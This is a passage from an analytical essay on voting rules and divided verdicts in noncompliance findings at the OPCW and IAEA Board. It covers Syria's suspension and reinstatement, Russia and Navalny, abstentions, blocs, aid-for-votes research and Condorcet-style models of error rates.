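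Syria lost the right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the Conference or the Council. It remained a member with all its duties and could still attend meetings and circulate documents. The OPCW had never before imposed such a penalty on a member. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", which seems fair, since President Bashar al-Assad's government did not change course.

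### How Syria got its rights back

Assad fell in December 2024. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that the new government accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the IIT's, in February 2025, and that from March inspectors visited declared and suspected sites, interviewed former experts and obtained documents they had been unable to see for more than a decade. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to an AP report in Newsday. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026.

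The 2021 suspension was supposed to end when the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure the Council had demanded. The new government could not meet that condition quickly, because it first had to find out what the old one had hidden. In November 2025 the Conference therefore let the Council decide on restoring Syria's rights, "taking into account any progress made". This decision, OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), also rules out its use as a precedent.

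The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 questions that inspectors had raised about its declaration were still open. Qatar submitted the draft with 66 co-sponsors, and the Council adopted it by consensus. The OPCW attributed the decision to a "significant change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The decision did not close the remaining questions or any criminal case over the attacks. In November 2026, the Conference held its first session since Syria regained its rights.

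The Conference had given the decision to the Council, which had the stricter voting rule. Fourteen Council members could have kept the suspension in place. That made no difference for Syria, because nobody objected. A state that had changed its conduct but not its government might find it harder to get 28 votes.

The suspension probably gave members something to offer the new government. On the day the Council restored Syria's rights, it also approved a plan to destroy chemicals at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and agreements for inspecting two storage sites. But Syria had already been cooperating for more than a year, so the prospect of regaining its vote can hardly have been its main motive.

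### No vote on Russia

In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. It later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia. In April the Council rejected Russia's proposal for a joint inquiry. The 15 votes against were enough alone to block it. Even if all 17 abstainers had voted yes, the proposal would have had only 23 votes, short of the required two-thirds. The vote showed that Russia's proposal had little support, but it was not a finding that Russia had carried out the attack.

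Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight inside Russia in August 2020, and the OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to a Novichok agent. At the Conference session that suspended Syria, 58 states signed a statement condemning the use of a chemical weapon against him "in the Russian Federation", which placed the attack in Russia without naming the attacker. They did not propose a decision. If all 58 had voted for a finding against Russia, more than 29 states would have had to vote no to block it, almost twice as many as had just opposed Syria's suspension. Some of the 58 might not have voted for a finding, though, since that is a bigger step than signing a statement.

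Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American dart frogs, in samples from his body. In March 2026, Germany (2026) told the Council that Russia had "developed a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme in violation of the Convention". Despite this serious accusation, Germany and its partners asked only for answers through the convention's clarification procedure.

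Russia dismissed the charges as "absurd insinuations" and said that the convention did not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Its legal argument is weak because, as FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) points out, the convention's definition covers any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, used for a prohibited purpose.

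On 4 May France sent a note about Russia's reply, which the Council's chair circulated in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France's note came exactly 60 days after the original request, so the accusers could by then have sought a special session of the Conference. But no member appears to have put a draft finding against Russia to a vote in the Council or the Conference over Salisbury, Navalny or the reported use of chemical agents in Ukraine. In February 2026 FDD complained that members had only made statements, kept Russia out of the Council's leadership and asked for clarification.

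The Council's threshold partly explains the absence of a finding against Russia. Syria was an isolated government whose guilt international investigators had established, yet the decisions against it passed with at most one vote to spare. A decision against Russia would have failed if it had lost two of those supporters. But the accusers could also have asked the Conference for a finding, where abstentions would not have hurt them, so the threshold cannot be the whole reason. A Conference finding would have carried no penalty, because suspension under Article XII first requires a request from the Council.

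A bigger obstacle is that no international body has named Russia as the culprit. The OPCW identified the poison in Salisbury and in Navalny's samples from 2020, but not who had used it. FDD writes that the OPCW "confirmed Russia's use" of banned agents, which is more than those results show. The IIT can name attackers only in Syria. States that voted against Syria could rely on its report, but in Russia's case they would need to rely on the accusing governments' intelligence. The European Union (2026) has called for a "timely attribution of responsibility" for chemical attacks in Ukraine, perhaps to fill that gap. Accusers also risk losing a vote, which Russia would present as an acquittal.

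Members have meanwhile kept Russia off the Council by not electing it since it lost its seat in 2023. In November 2025 it got 51 votes, against 122 for Slovenia and 107 for Slovakia, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* (2025). A year later it got 46 and lost to Poland and Estonia, its fourth defeat in a row, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Syria also lost its chance of a Council seat in 2021, but only after a formal finding and with a published reason. Russia can still vote in the Conference and stand again, but no decision specifies what it would have to do to win.

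According to Vesti.ru (2026), a Russian state news site, Tarabrin complained after the 2026 election that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the Council's seats. If he is right, that bloc has at least 14 seats and can block any decision of substance. To adopt one, it would need up to 14 votes from other members.

### The IAEA's votes under the OPCW's rules

Under the OPCW Council's rule, a finding by the IAEA Board would need 24 yes votes. The table applies both OPCW rules to the Board's main decisions on Iran and to its 2011 finding against Syria.

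| IAEA decision | Yes–no–abstained | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of those present and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran: finding, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Fails by 2 | Passes: 16 needed |
| Iran: referral, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Passes | Passes: 20 needed |
| Syria: finding and referral, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | Fails by 7 | Passes: 16 needed |
| Iran: finding, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Fails by 5 | Passes: 15 needed |
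| Iran: finding restated, June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Fails by 3 | Passes: 16 needed |
| Iran: referral, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Fails by 1 | Passes: 18 needed |

All six decisions pass under the Conference's rule, but only the 2006 referral passes under the Council's. The two decisions on North Korea, in 1993 and 2003, would have passed under either rule. Since few states ever vote no, requiring two-thirds of the votes cast instead of a simple majority would make little difference at the Board, but counting abstentions in the total would make a large one.

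The September 2026 referral is so close that its outcome depends on whether the two-thirds rule counts the member that had lost its vote over unpaid dues. If the total included only the 34 members entitled to vote, two-thirds would be 23, and the referral would pass. The Chemical Weapons Convention refers to "all its members", which suggests that such a state still counts towards the total, with the same effect as a vote against.

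These recalculations assume that governments would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is unlikely. Governments that abstain at the IAEA know that their abstentions don't block a text, and some might vote yes if they did. Sponsors would also adapt. In September 2026 they would have needed only one more vote, and might have got it by softening a sentence, as Spain did at the OPCW in 2016. In June 2025 they would have had to win over five more members, a day before Israel attacked Iran.

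All the OPCW's decisions against Syria would also have passed under the IAEA's simple-majority rule, but that rule might have changed what the Council voted on. In October 2016 the United States seems to have lacked the two-thirds majority it needed for its own draft, and it accepted a milder text. Under the IAEA's rule it could probably have passed its draft that month, including the reference to sanctions.

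## Abstentions, bloc voting and the legitimacy of divided verdicts

Eight members of the IAEA Board abstained when it referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names five of them: Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand. The first four had also abstained on the finding of noncompliance in June 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

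A government may abstain because it doubts the evidence, wants to help a friendly government, fears reprisals or dislikes the procedure, and the tally looks the same in every case. Some governments give their reasons in a short speech, called an explanation of vote, in which they seldom dispute the facts.

### The reasons governments give

South Africa voted for a resolution criticising Iran in June 2022. Its *NPT Safeguards in Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) says that Iran had been given "ample time and opportunity" to answer the inspectors, and that the resolution did not advance a political agenda. Five months later South Africa abstained on the next resolution, although the case against Iran had not weakened. Its *Explanation of Vote* (2022) says that South Africa was still "gravely concerned" that Iran had made no progress in providing answers about three sites, but thought that frequent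 resolutions on one subject lose their value and wanted to give the Director General's latest contacts with Iran a chance.

A government may vote for a finding of noncompliance even if it thinks the evidence does not support it. India voted for the IAEA Board's 2005 finding against Iran, yet India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) calls that finding "not justified". India supported the text because it kept the case at the IAEA in Vienna and left referral to the Security Council for later.

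At the OPCW, India abstained on both the 2020 finding against Syria and the 2021 suspension of Syria's rights. In 2020 India told the Executive Council that it had seen the investigators' report on the attacks at Ltamenah. It did not dispute the report, but wanted to resolve the matter through dialogue with Syria. India (2021) added that investigations must respect the "delicate balance of power and responsibility" in the Chemical Weapons Convention. India had voted in 2018 against creating the team that wrote the report, so it was probably objecting to the team's mandate.

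Mexico had voted for that team but abstained on Syria's suspension. Mexico (2021) supported the investigations but opposed the penalty because it did not want to exclude anyone from the negotiating table. South Africa (2021), which also abstained, regretted the lack of consensus and the polarisation "along geo-political lines", but said that all members must abide by the organisation's decisions.

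A state that objects to voting may still vote rather than abstain. The day before the suspension, Brazil (2021) complained that the Conference was about to decide three items by vote. It also said that the OPCW's reports contained "ample evidence" of repeated chemical attacks in the Syrian conflict, but did not say who had carried them out. Brazil then voted for the suspension.

Governments are less likely to admit to loyalty or fear. Pakistan, which borders Iran, abstained in June 2025. *IAEA declares Tehran deficient on nuclear obligations* (2025), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes abstention as the country's standing policy since 2005. If Pakistan abstains whatever the inspectors report, its abstention is not evidence of the report's quality. India abstained in June 2022, just before Iran's foreign minister visited the country, and The Tribune's *India abstains from vote on Iran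 at IAEA* praised India for withstanding Western pressure. Rauf's story of the ambassador who lost his post after an abstention suggests that such pressure can be severe.

Some delegates avoid even abstaining. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, watched the 2021 session by webcast and noticed that some representatives left the room before the vote on Syria.

Governments explain their votes in public, so they probably understate how much loyalty and fear influenced them. But a government that doubted the evidence would have little reason to hide its doubts, especially if it wanted to help the accused. India, Mexico and South Africa did not challenge the investigators' account of what had happened in Syria, which suggests that they did not doubt it.

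### Blocs at the OPCW

FDD's 2021 memo also sorted the OPCW's members by their record in the 29 votes it had counted. It found that 27 states often voted with Russia and 38 often abstained. FDD placed a state in the first group if it voted "adversely" at least seven times out of 15 in the Conference or five times out of 14 in the Executive Council. It placed a state in the second group if it abstained at least four times in either body.

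The memo is useful because few others have counted these votes, but FDD wanted to show Washington which governments to lobby and grouped states accordingly. The 29 votes it counts include votes on budgets and agendas as well as on Syria. According to The Trench, some states voted against budgets because they objected to giving unspent money to the new investigators, or because they wanted more spent on international cooperation. States with a seat on the Council also had about twice as many chances to be placed in one of the groups as states without a seat.

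According to FDD, the proportion of states with at least four adverse votes or abstentions varies widely by region. FDD lists 10 of 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa, 18 of 38 in Asia, 18 of 48 in the rest of Africa, 9 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none in Western Europe.

The Non-Aligned Movement was a loose bloc. Of the 135 OPCW members that belong to it or observe its meetings, 75 were in neither of FDD's groups. In July 2020 Azerbaijan addressed the Council on behalf of the movement's members and China (Non-Aligned Movement and China, 2020). When the Council then voted on the finding against Syria, only China, Russia and Iran voted no.

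The memo appeared 13 days before the Conference suspended Syria's rights, so the suspension vote is a good test of the memo's categories. At least 12 of the states it lists as voting with Russia did not vote against the suspension. Six abstained, including South Africa and Vietnam, five were absent or had not registered, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo voted for it. Argentina, Brazil, El Salvador and Senegal, which the memo lists as abstainers, also voted for it. A state's general record therefore did not reliably predict its vote on a specific finding.

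Zanders, who writes The Trench, broke the suspension vote down by the OPCW's five regional groups. The last column of the table shows yes votes as a share of all states that voted or abstained.

| Regional group | Members | Yes | No | Abstained | Absent or not registered | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 24 | 39% |
| Asia | 56 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 15 | 39% |
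| Eastern Europe | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 86% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 82% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 97% |
| All | 193 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 57 | 64% |

Zanders's conclusion that a majority in every region supported the suspension is true only if abstentions are left out. In Africa and Asia, fewer than half of the states taking part voted yes, and in Africa only about a fifth of all members did. Russia exaggerated much further in the other direction. According to a United Nations meeting summary, it told the Security Council that only six Western states had voted in favour. The roll call shows 28 yes votes from the Western group and 59 from elsewhere.

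Zanders compared this vote with the June 2018 vote that created the investigative team and found that 64 of the 193 members had changed category. No state went from yes to no. Eight states, including India and South Africa, went from no to abstaining, while Botswana and the Philippines went from no to yes. Seven states, six of them from Latin America, went from abstaining to yes, but six others, including Nigeria, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, went from yes to abstaining. The change was largest in Africa, where votes against fell from seven to one and abstentions rose from seven to 16.

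Between the two votes, the investigators published two reports blaming Syria, which may have made it harder to defend Syria openly. Zanders cautions that states' reasons for changing position cannot be inferred from the figures. The proposals also differed, and a government could accept an investigation but still oppose a penalty, as Mexico did.

### The charge of politicisation

China, Iran and Russia argued against divided verdicts in their *Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), made on the day the IAEA Board referred Iran. They called the June 2025 finding "politically motivated and far-fetched", said that it had "paved the way" for the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and complained that the new draft did not mention those attacks. The Arms Control Association quotes the statement as warning that the referral risked politicising a technical matter, but in the full text that warning concerns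 a separate request for reports on Security Council resolutions that the three governments consider expired.

Iran (2026) went further, calling the draft "a political tool, not a technical document". It argued that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material, and that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015. It also pointed out that the United States, a sponsor of the resolution, was attacking the country it accused.

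The argument that divided votes weaken the legitimacy of noncompliance findings is a serious one. Whether a state has hidden nuclear material is a question of fact, but the 35 delegates on the IAEA Board of Governors decide it by voting on instructions from their capitals. Most of them cannot check the evidence themselves. One accuser was at war with the accused state and still had a vote. Outsiders cannot tell whether a majority formed because of alliances or because the evidence persuaded its members. Iran has used the division on the Board to make this point. When the June 2026 resolution passed, Iran's mission in Vienna called the result "a shaky vote", according to Dawn's *Iran vows to protect 'inalienable rights' of pursuing nuclear activities* (2026).

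Supporters of these findings mainly reply that the facts come from the inspectors. In June 2025 Australia told the Board that the Director General's report was "clear, detailed and objective" and its findings grave. In September 2026 the sponsors' statement, published by the UK government, quoted the Director General's conclusion that Iran's refusal of access was a matter of "compliance with the NPT Safeguards Agreement". The United Kingdom (2020) also based its case against Syria on the investigators' report, which it said left no room for reasonable doubt.

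Iran's specific objections are weaker than its general one. The Board had not accused Iran of diverting material, but a finding should not require proof of diversion, because a state could then avoid one by keeping inspectors away from the evidence. The Board's 2015 decision also does not help Iran much, because the 2025 finding concerned Iran's conduct since 2019.

The objection that an attacker sat among the judges is harder to dismiss, but its presence did not decide the vote. Without the four main sponsors, the referral would still have passed by 19 votes to 3. Thirteen other states co-sponsored the text. Even if all of them had seats on the Board and none of the 17 sponsors had voted, there would still have been at least six votes in favor and three against.

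Blocking a finding is also political. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators who had blamed Syria and then opposed the team that replaced them. Iran (2021) called the new team's mandate "illegal", and Russia called the day of Syria's suspension "a black day" for the OPCW. Neither government proposed another body that could name an attacker over Syria's objection. Requiring their agreement would have left the decision to Syria's closest supporters.

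The charge of political bias is stronger when it concerns which cases reach a vote. Inspectors supply the facts, but governments decide whether and when to propose a finding, so an accurate report on one state does not show that the IAEA Board would treat another the same way. The Board settled South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments in 2004 with a chair's summary and found Iran in noncompliance a year later. The cases differed greatly in scale and in how long the concealment lasted, but South Korea was also an American ally.

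FDD's memo also supports the critics to some extent. It advises Washington to use its good relations with frequent abstainers to "secure votes". It suggests that Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority might be persuaded because they want American funding, and notes that Sudan is "in dire need of U.S. funds".

### Aid and votes

Several studies have tested whether governments pay for votes in international bodies. Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 seats go to states elected for two-year terms. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the aid a country received during its term with the aid it received at other times. American aid rose by 59 per cent during a term and UN aid by 8 per cent. The effect was larger in years of important diplomatic events, and its timing closely matched the country's election to the Council and its departure.

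Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found a similar pattern at the international lenders. *Development Aid and International Politics* covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and finds that temporary Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading*, which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, finds that they were also more likely to take part in an International Monetary Fund programme.

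These studies measure payments to states that have a vote, but they do not show that the payments changed any votes. Some of the money may have bought only goodwill or a hearing. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele 2008) examined votes directly. Using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002, it found strong evidence that American aid, especially grants and general budget support, made recipients vote with the United States more often. It found no comparable pattern for aid from the other large Western donors or Japan.

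None of this research covers findings of noncompliance, but the conditions are similar. The IAEA Board also has elected members who serve short terms, and its votes on Iran matter a great deal to Washington. India's votes in 2005 and 2006 are a plausible example. In July 2005 the United States had promised India civil nuclear trade, which needed Congress's approval. Before the vote on referral, the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the agreement would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India voted for the referral. Its interest in the agreement may also explain why it supported a finding that it called unjustified.

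Such pressure does not always work. Egypt, among the largest recipients of American military aid, abstained on Iran in both June 2025 and September 2026. The studies also contain little evidence on what Russia and China offer governments that vote no or abstain, so they cannot show which side gains more from such deals. A government may also be paid to support a correct finding. Evidence of vote-buying is therefore a reason to give less weight to the number of yes votes and to look more closely at the inspectors' report.

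### Whether a split weakens a verdict

Research on public opinion suggests that approval by an international body matters, but most of this research concerns war. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, studied American presidents' approval ratings during military disputes from 1945 to 2001. Ratings rose by up to nine points more when the Security Council supported the American action. The Council has supported few such actions, so the estimate depends on few cases.

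Scholars disagree about why approval has this effect. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, argues that people look to the Council for reassurance about the consequences of an action, in particular that other powers will tolerate it, rather than for an independent judgment. On this view, opposition from Russia and China weakens a verdict however good the evidence is.

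Chapman (2011), in *Securing Approval*, argues that a vote of support from a state that usually objects is informative, while an objection from that state is not. By this reasoning, the Russian and Chinese votes for referring Iran in 2006 were strong evidence that the case was serious, and their no votes in 2026 revealed little. A change of vote by a less predictable state should reveal more. South Africa's yes vote in June 2022 and its return to abstaining that November were both informative in this way, although its explanation shows that its view of the facts had not changed.

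The closest experimental evidence on how the size of a majority affects acceptance of a decision concerns a domestic court. In *Courting the Public*, Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) gave participants accounts of US Supreme Court decisions that differed in the size of the majority and in whether they followed precedent. Participants were more willing to accept decisions with large majorities, even when they disliked the outcome.

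That result probably applies only in part to findings of noncompliance. Judges are supposed to decide for themselves, so a judge's dissent suggests that the law is unclear. Few people would draw the same conclusion from a Russian vote against a finding on Syria. No experiment seems to have varied the majority behind a finding of noncompliance. In addition, the participants in these studies were members of the American public, while the effect of a finding depends mainly on officials who decide whether to apply sanctions, license exports or admit inspectors.

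### When a divided verdict still carries authority

A better test is whether states that did not support a verdict later act on it. Syria's suspension does well on this test. When the OPCW Conference debated the terms for restoring Syria's rights in November 2025, Brazil (2025) asked it to delete the phrase "any progress" because the 2021 decision required "concrete and verifiable" progress on specific criteria. India (2025), which had abstained on the 2021 decision, urged consensus but treated the decision's conditions as binding, noting that Syria's return would depend on the concrete progress they required.

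The published evidence helps explain why abstainers such as India could later accept the decision without contradicting themselves. The investigators had set out their case against Syria in detail, and the abstainers had never said it was wrong. The undeclared bombs found in 2026 confirmed the Council's 2020 finding, so the nine abstentions on it were not a sign of a weak case.

The referral of Iran has narrower support. No African state was among the 17 sponsors and co-sponsors, and Japan was the only one from Asia. India, Brazil and Egypt voted to refer Iran in February 2006 but abstained in September 2026. The inspectors' evidence of noncompliance was, if anything, more complete the second time, so the abstentions more likely reflect the attacks on Iran and distrust of the sponsors. They still matter, because India and Brazil are large economies whose companies and banks would have to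 apply any sanctions.

Who dissents matters more than how many do when the dissenters can block further action. Three states voted against referring Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and three in 2026, but only the 2026 group included states with a veto there.

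## How voting rules trade false findings against missed breaches

If council members voted only on the evidence, one could calculate how often each voting rule would lead to a wrong verdict, either by missing a breach or by condemning an innocent state. Requiring more votes for a finding of noncompliance makes false findings rarer and missed breaches more common, but the number of extra breaches missed for each false finding avoided differs greatly from one threshold to the next.

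### Fifteen members who judge for themselves

Suppose that each of n members votes yes with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance of at least k yes votes is then

P(k or more) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For unanimity, k equals n and the formula shrinks to pⁿ.

Suppose a council has 15 members and none abstains. Each votes yes with probability 0.8 if the accused state breached the treaty and 0.2 if it did not.

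| Yes votes needed | Breaches missed | Innocent states condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 0.08% |
| 10 (two-thirds of all members) | 6.1% | 0.01% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 96.5% | about 3 in 100 billion |

Under majority rule, the council is right 99.6 per cent of the time, far more often than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this result to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. According to *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026), the voters must be equally competent, independent of one another and right more often than wrong. Under these conditions, a majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

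Unanimity misses more breaches as the group grows, because each extra member might mistakenly vote no. Consensus minus one hardly helps, since the 14 members other than the accused would all recognise a breach only 4.4 per cent of the time. Reverse consensus would miss almost no breaches, but it would let 96.5 per cent of false findings stand if no independent panel had screened them first.

The threshold works as a standard of proof. In this example each yes vote multiplies the odds of guilt by four (0.8 divided by 0.2) and each no vote divides them by four. If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds of guilt are 4 to 1 after a vote of 8 to 7 and 1,024 to 1 after a vote of 10 to 5. But if only one accusation in ten is true, the accused is still more likely innocent than guilty after a vote of 8 to 7.

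The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If guilty and innocent states come before the council equally often, a council applying his ratio would require nine votes to find a breach. Raising the requirement from eight votes to nine lets off four guilty states for every innocent one it spares, while raising it from nine to ten lets off 64.

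A voting rule's error rates depend heavily on how often delegations judge correctly, which nobody has measured. In the OPCW's Executive Council, 29 of 41 members, or 71 per cent, voted for the 2020 finding against Syria, which later discoveries supported. If each of the 41 voted yes with probability 0.7 whenever a state was guilty, the Council's 28-vote rule would miss about a third of breaches, while a simple majority of 21 would miss less than 1 per cent.

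### When members vote together

Delegations don't judge independently, because they belong to blocs and consult allies before they vote. Suppose first that the 15 members form five blocs of three, and that each bloc votes as one and is right with probability 0.8. Now suppose that six members form a single bloc, also right with probability 0.8, while the other nine decide for themselves. Each cell in the table gives breaches missed, followed by innocent states condemned.

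| Rule | 15 independent members | Five blocs of three | One bloc of six, nine independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.4% / 0.4% | 5.8% / 5.8% | 11.3% / 11.3% |
| Two-thirds of all members | 6.1% / 0.01% | 26.3% / 0.7% | 20.2% / 1.7% |
| Unanimity | 96.5% / almost 0 | 67.2% / 0.03% | 89.3% / almost 0 |

Bloc voting makes a majority at least ten times as likely to be wrong. It also weakens the protection that a two-thirds rule gives to the innocent, because a single mistake can supply three or six votes. A unanimity rule misses fewer breaches with blocs than without them, because fewer separate judgments have to agree.

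A standard formula converts such votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it for majority votes in teams of AI models, and it applies equally to governments. If ρ is the average correlation between two members' votes (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), then N votes carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With five blocs of three, each member always agrees with two of the other 14, so ρ is one-seventh and the 15 votes are equivalent to five independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about four.

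The formula is only an approximation. The single bloc of six and the five small blocs both give an average correlation of one-seventh and an equivalent of five votes, but a majority makes almost twice as many mistakes with the single bloc. One large bloc causes more mistakes than several small ones with the same average correlation because it comes close to deciding the result by itself.

Adding members doesn't help much either. With a correlation of 0.2, a board of 35 is equivalent to about 4.5 independent votes, and a board of any size is equivalent to at most five. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same point about highly correlated voters in general.

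Surprisingly little deference can produce correlations of this size. In a model that Karge analyses, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses private judgment. If the leader is as competent as everyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π². Fifteen delegations that followed the same leader 38 per cent of the time would count as about five independent ones, and at 45 per cent they would count as about four.

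Karge also gives a limit, 37.5 per cent in this example, beyond which a large group loses its advantage. Below that level, most members of a large council would still vote correctly when the leader was wrong. Above it, the council would tend to be wrong whenever the leader was, one time in five, which would make it about as reliable as a single member.

The inspectors' report influences delegations more than any other opinion does. A delegation that relies on it will usually vote better than one that relies on its own guesses, but if the report is wrong, every delegation that trusted it will be wrong too. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between voters' competence and their independence. At the IAEA, no voting rule can correct an error that most members have taken from the same report.

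Some governments would vote the same way whatever the inspectors found. If a few of them are loyal allies of the accused, they increase missed breaches far more under a high threshold than under a low one. Suppose three of the 15 members always vote no, and the other 12 judge as before. A simple majority then misses 7 per cent of breaches, but a rule requiring ten votes misses 44 per cent, because ten of the remaining 12 must vote yes.

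Pressure can also produce yes votes. *When Consensus Acquits* defends a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. If someone may have captured the judges, observers can't tell a panel that truly agrees from a captured one, so a little dissent is reassuring. A treaty council could hardly adopt the rule, because an accused member could then acquit itself by voting for its own condemnation. But the argument gives another reason to be cautious about votes won by pressure or aid.

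### Voting strategically under unanimity

The analysis so far assumes that each member votes according to its own evidence. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that sensible jurors might not vote this way, and that juries could then convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule.

A juror's vote matters only if it changes the verdict. Under unanimity, a no vote changes the verdict only when everyone else votes yes. A juror with doubts can therefore reason that if their vote matters, the other 14 jurors have all seen signs of guilt, and their own doubts are probably mistaken. If the others vote honestly, the odds of guilt in that case are about 67 million to one, so the doubter votes yes.

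But other doubters reason the same way, so their yes votes are weaker evidence of guilt than they appear. In equilibrium, doubters vote yes just often enough that a doubter with the deciding vote has no reason to prefer either verdict. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and members want a finding whenever guilt is more likely than not, a doubter on the council of 15 votes yes about 85 per cent of the time. The council then misses 37 per cent of breaches and condemns 14 per cent of innocent states. Under majority rule, each error rate would be 0.4 per cent.

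Members who insist on being 90 per cent sure do better, but under unanimity they still condemn 0.7 per cent of innocent states, about nine times as many as under a nine-vote rule. A larger council doesn't solve the problem. Under unanimity, the chance of convicting the innocent never falls towards zero, however many jurors there are, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "jury paradox". In the first version of the example, that chance settles at about 16 per cent.

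Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997 working paper, published in a journal in 2000), restores two features of real trials. The first is the possibility of a mistrial. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote also matters when all the others want to acquit, so a juror who votes guilty against the evidence risks blocking a correct acquittal. The second is communication among jurors before they vote. With either change, Coughlan finds general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

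The mistrial argument applies only partly to treaty councils. A failed finding is more like a mistrial than an acquittal, because accusers can usually try again, but the same governments with the same interests will judge the retry. Retrials would also be frequent. A jury of 15 honest members, each right four times in five, would need 28 trials on average to reach a unanimous verdict.

Coughlan's argument about communication is more useful and is the best theoretical case for the long consultations in Vienna. If all 15 members honestly reported what their evidence suggested and then voted for whichever verdict most reports supported, unanimity would have the same 0.4 per cent error rates as a majority. This works only if everyone would want the same verdict given the same facts. An ally of the accused that wants it to escape has no reason to report honestly, and under unanimity it can block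 the finding anyway. Feddersen, quoted in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, also says that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought."

*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites theoretical work showing that the same strategic votes and wrongful convictions can occur even when people vote one after another and later voters know how earlier ones voted. The League Assembly voted this way, aloud, in 1933.

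Delegates probably seldom reason like these jurors, because they vote on instructions and often know the count in advance. However, ordinary consensus can lead to a similar result without such reasoning, because many governments that doubt a text stay silent. Suppose that members of the council of 15 judge as before but only one doubter in four formally objects. Consensus would then miss 54 per cent of breaches and condemn 3.5 per cent of innocent states, which is worse than a simple majority on both measures.

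One remedy is to let members who have doubts vote no without vetoing the decision. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) describes research on rules that require a majority and offer the veto as a separate choice. For findings of noncompliance, though, the accused and its allies would presumably veto every time.

### Why governments still want a veto

On error rates alone, unanimity is a poor rule for findings unless members share their evidence honestly, but states may want it for other reasons. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two drawbacks of any voting rule. The first is the harm a member expects from decisions that others make against its will. This harm falls as the required majority rises, and disappears under unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the concessions that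 the last holdouts can demand. It rises with the required majority, most steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

A government that fears sanctions against itself or a close partner will give great weight to avoiding false findings and ask for a veto. But Maggi and Morelli (2003) point out in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that the classic argument for unanimity is that it allows only changes that leave nobody worse off. A finding nearly always leaves the accused worse off, so applying this argument to each case separately would rule out almost all findings. The argument fits the drafting of a treaty better, when each government decides whether being able to catch others is worth the risk of an unwelcome finding.

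Maggi and Morelli (2006) offer a different explanation. They argue that a majority rule would nearly always be best for members who did not know which side of future disputes they would be on, if someone could enforce decisions. International organisations usually have no enforcer, so an outvoted member will comply only if it finds that worthwhile.

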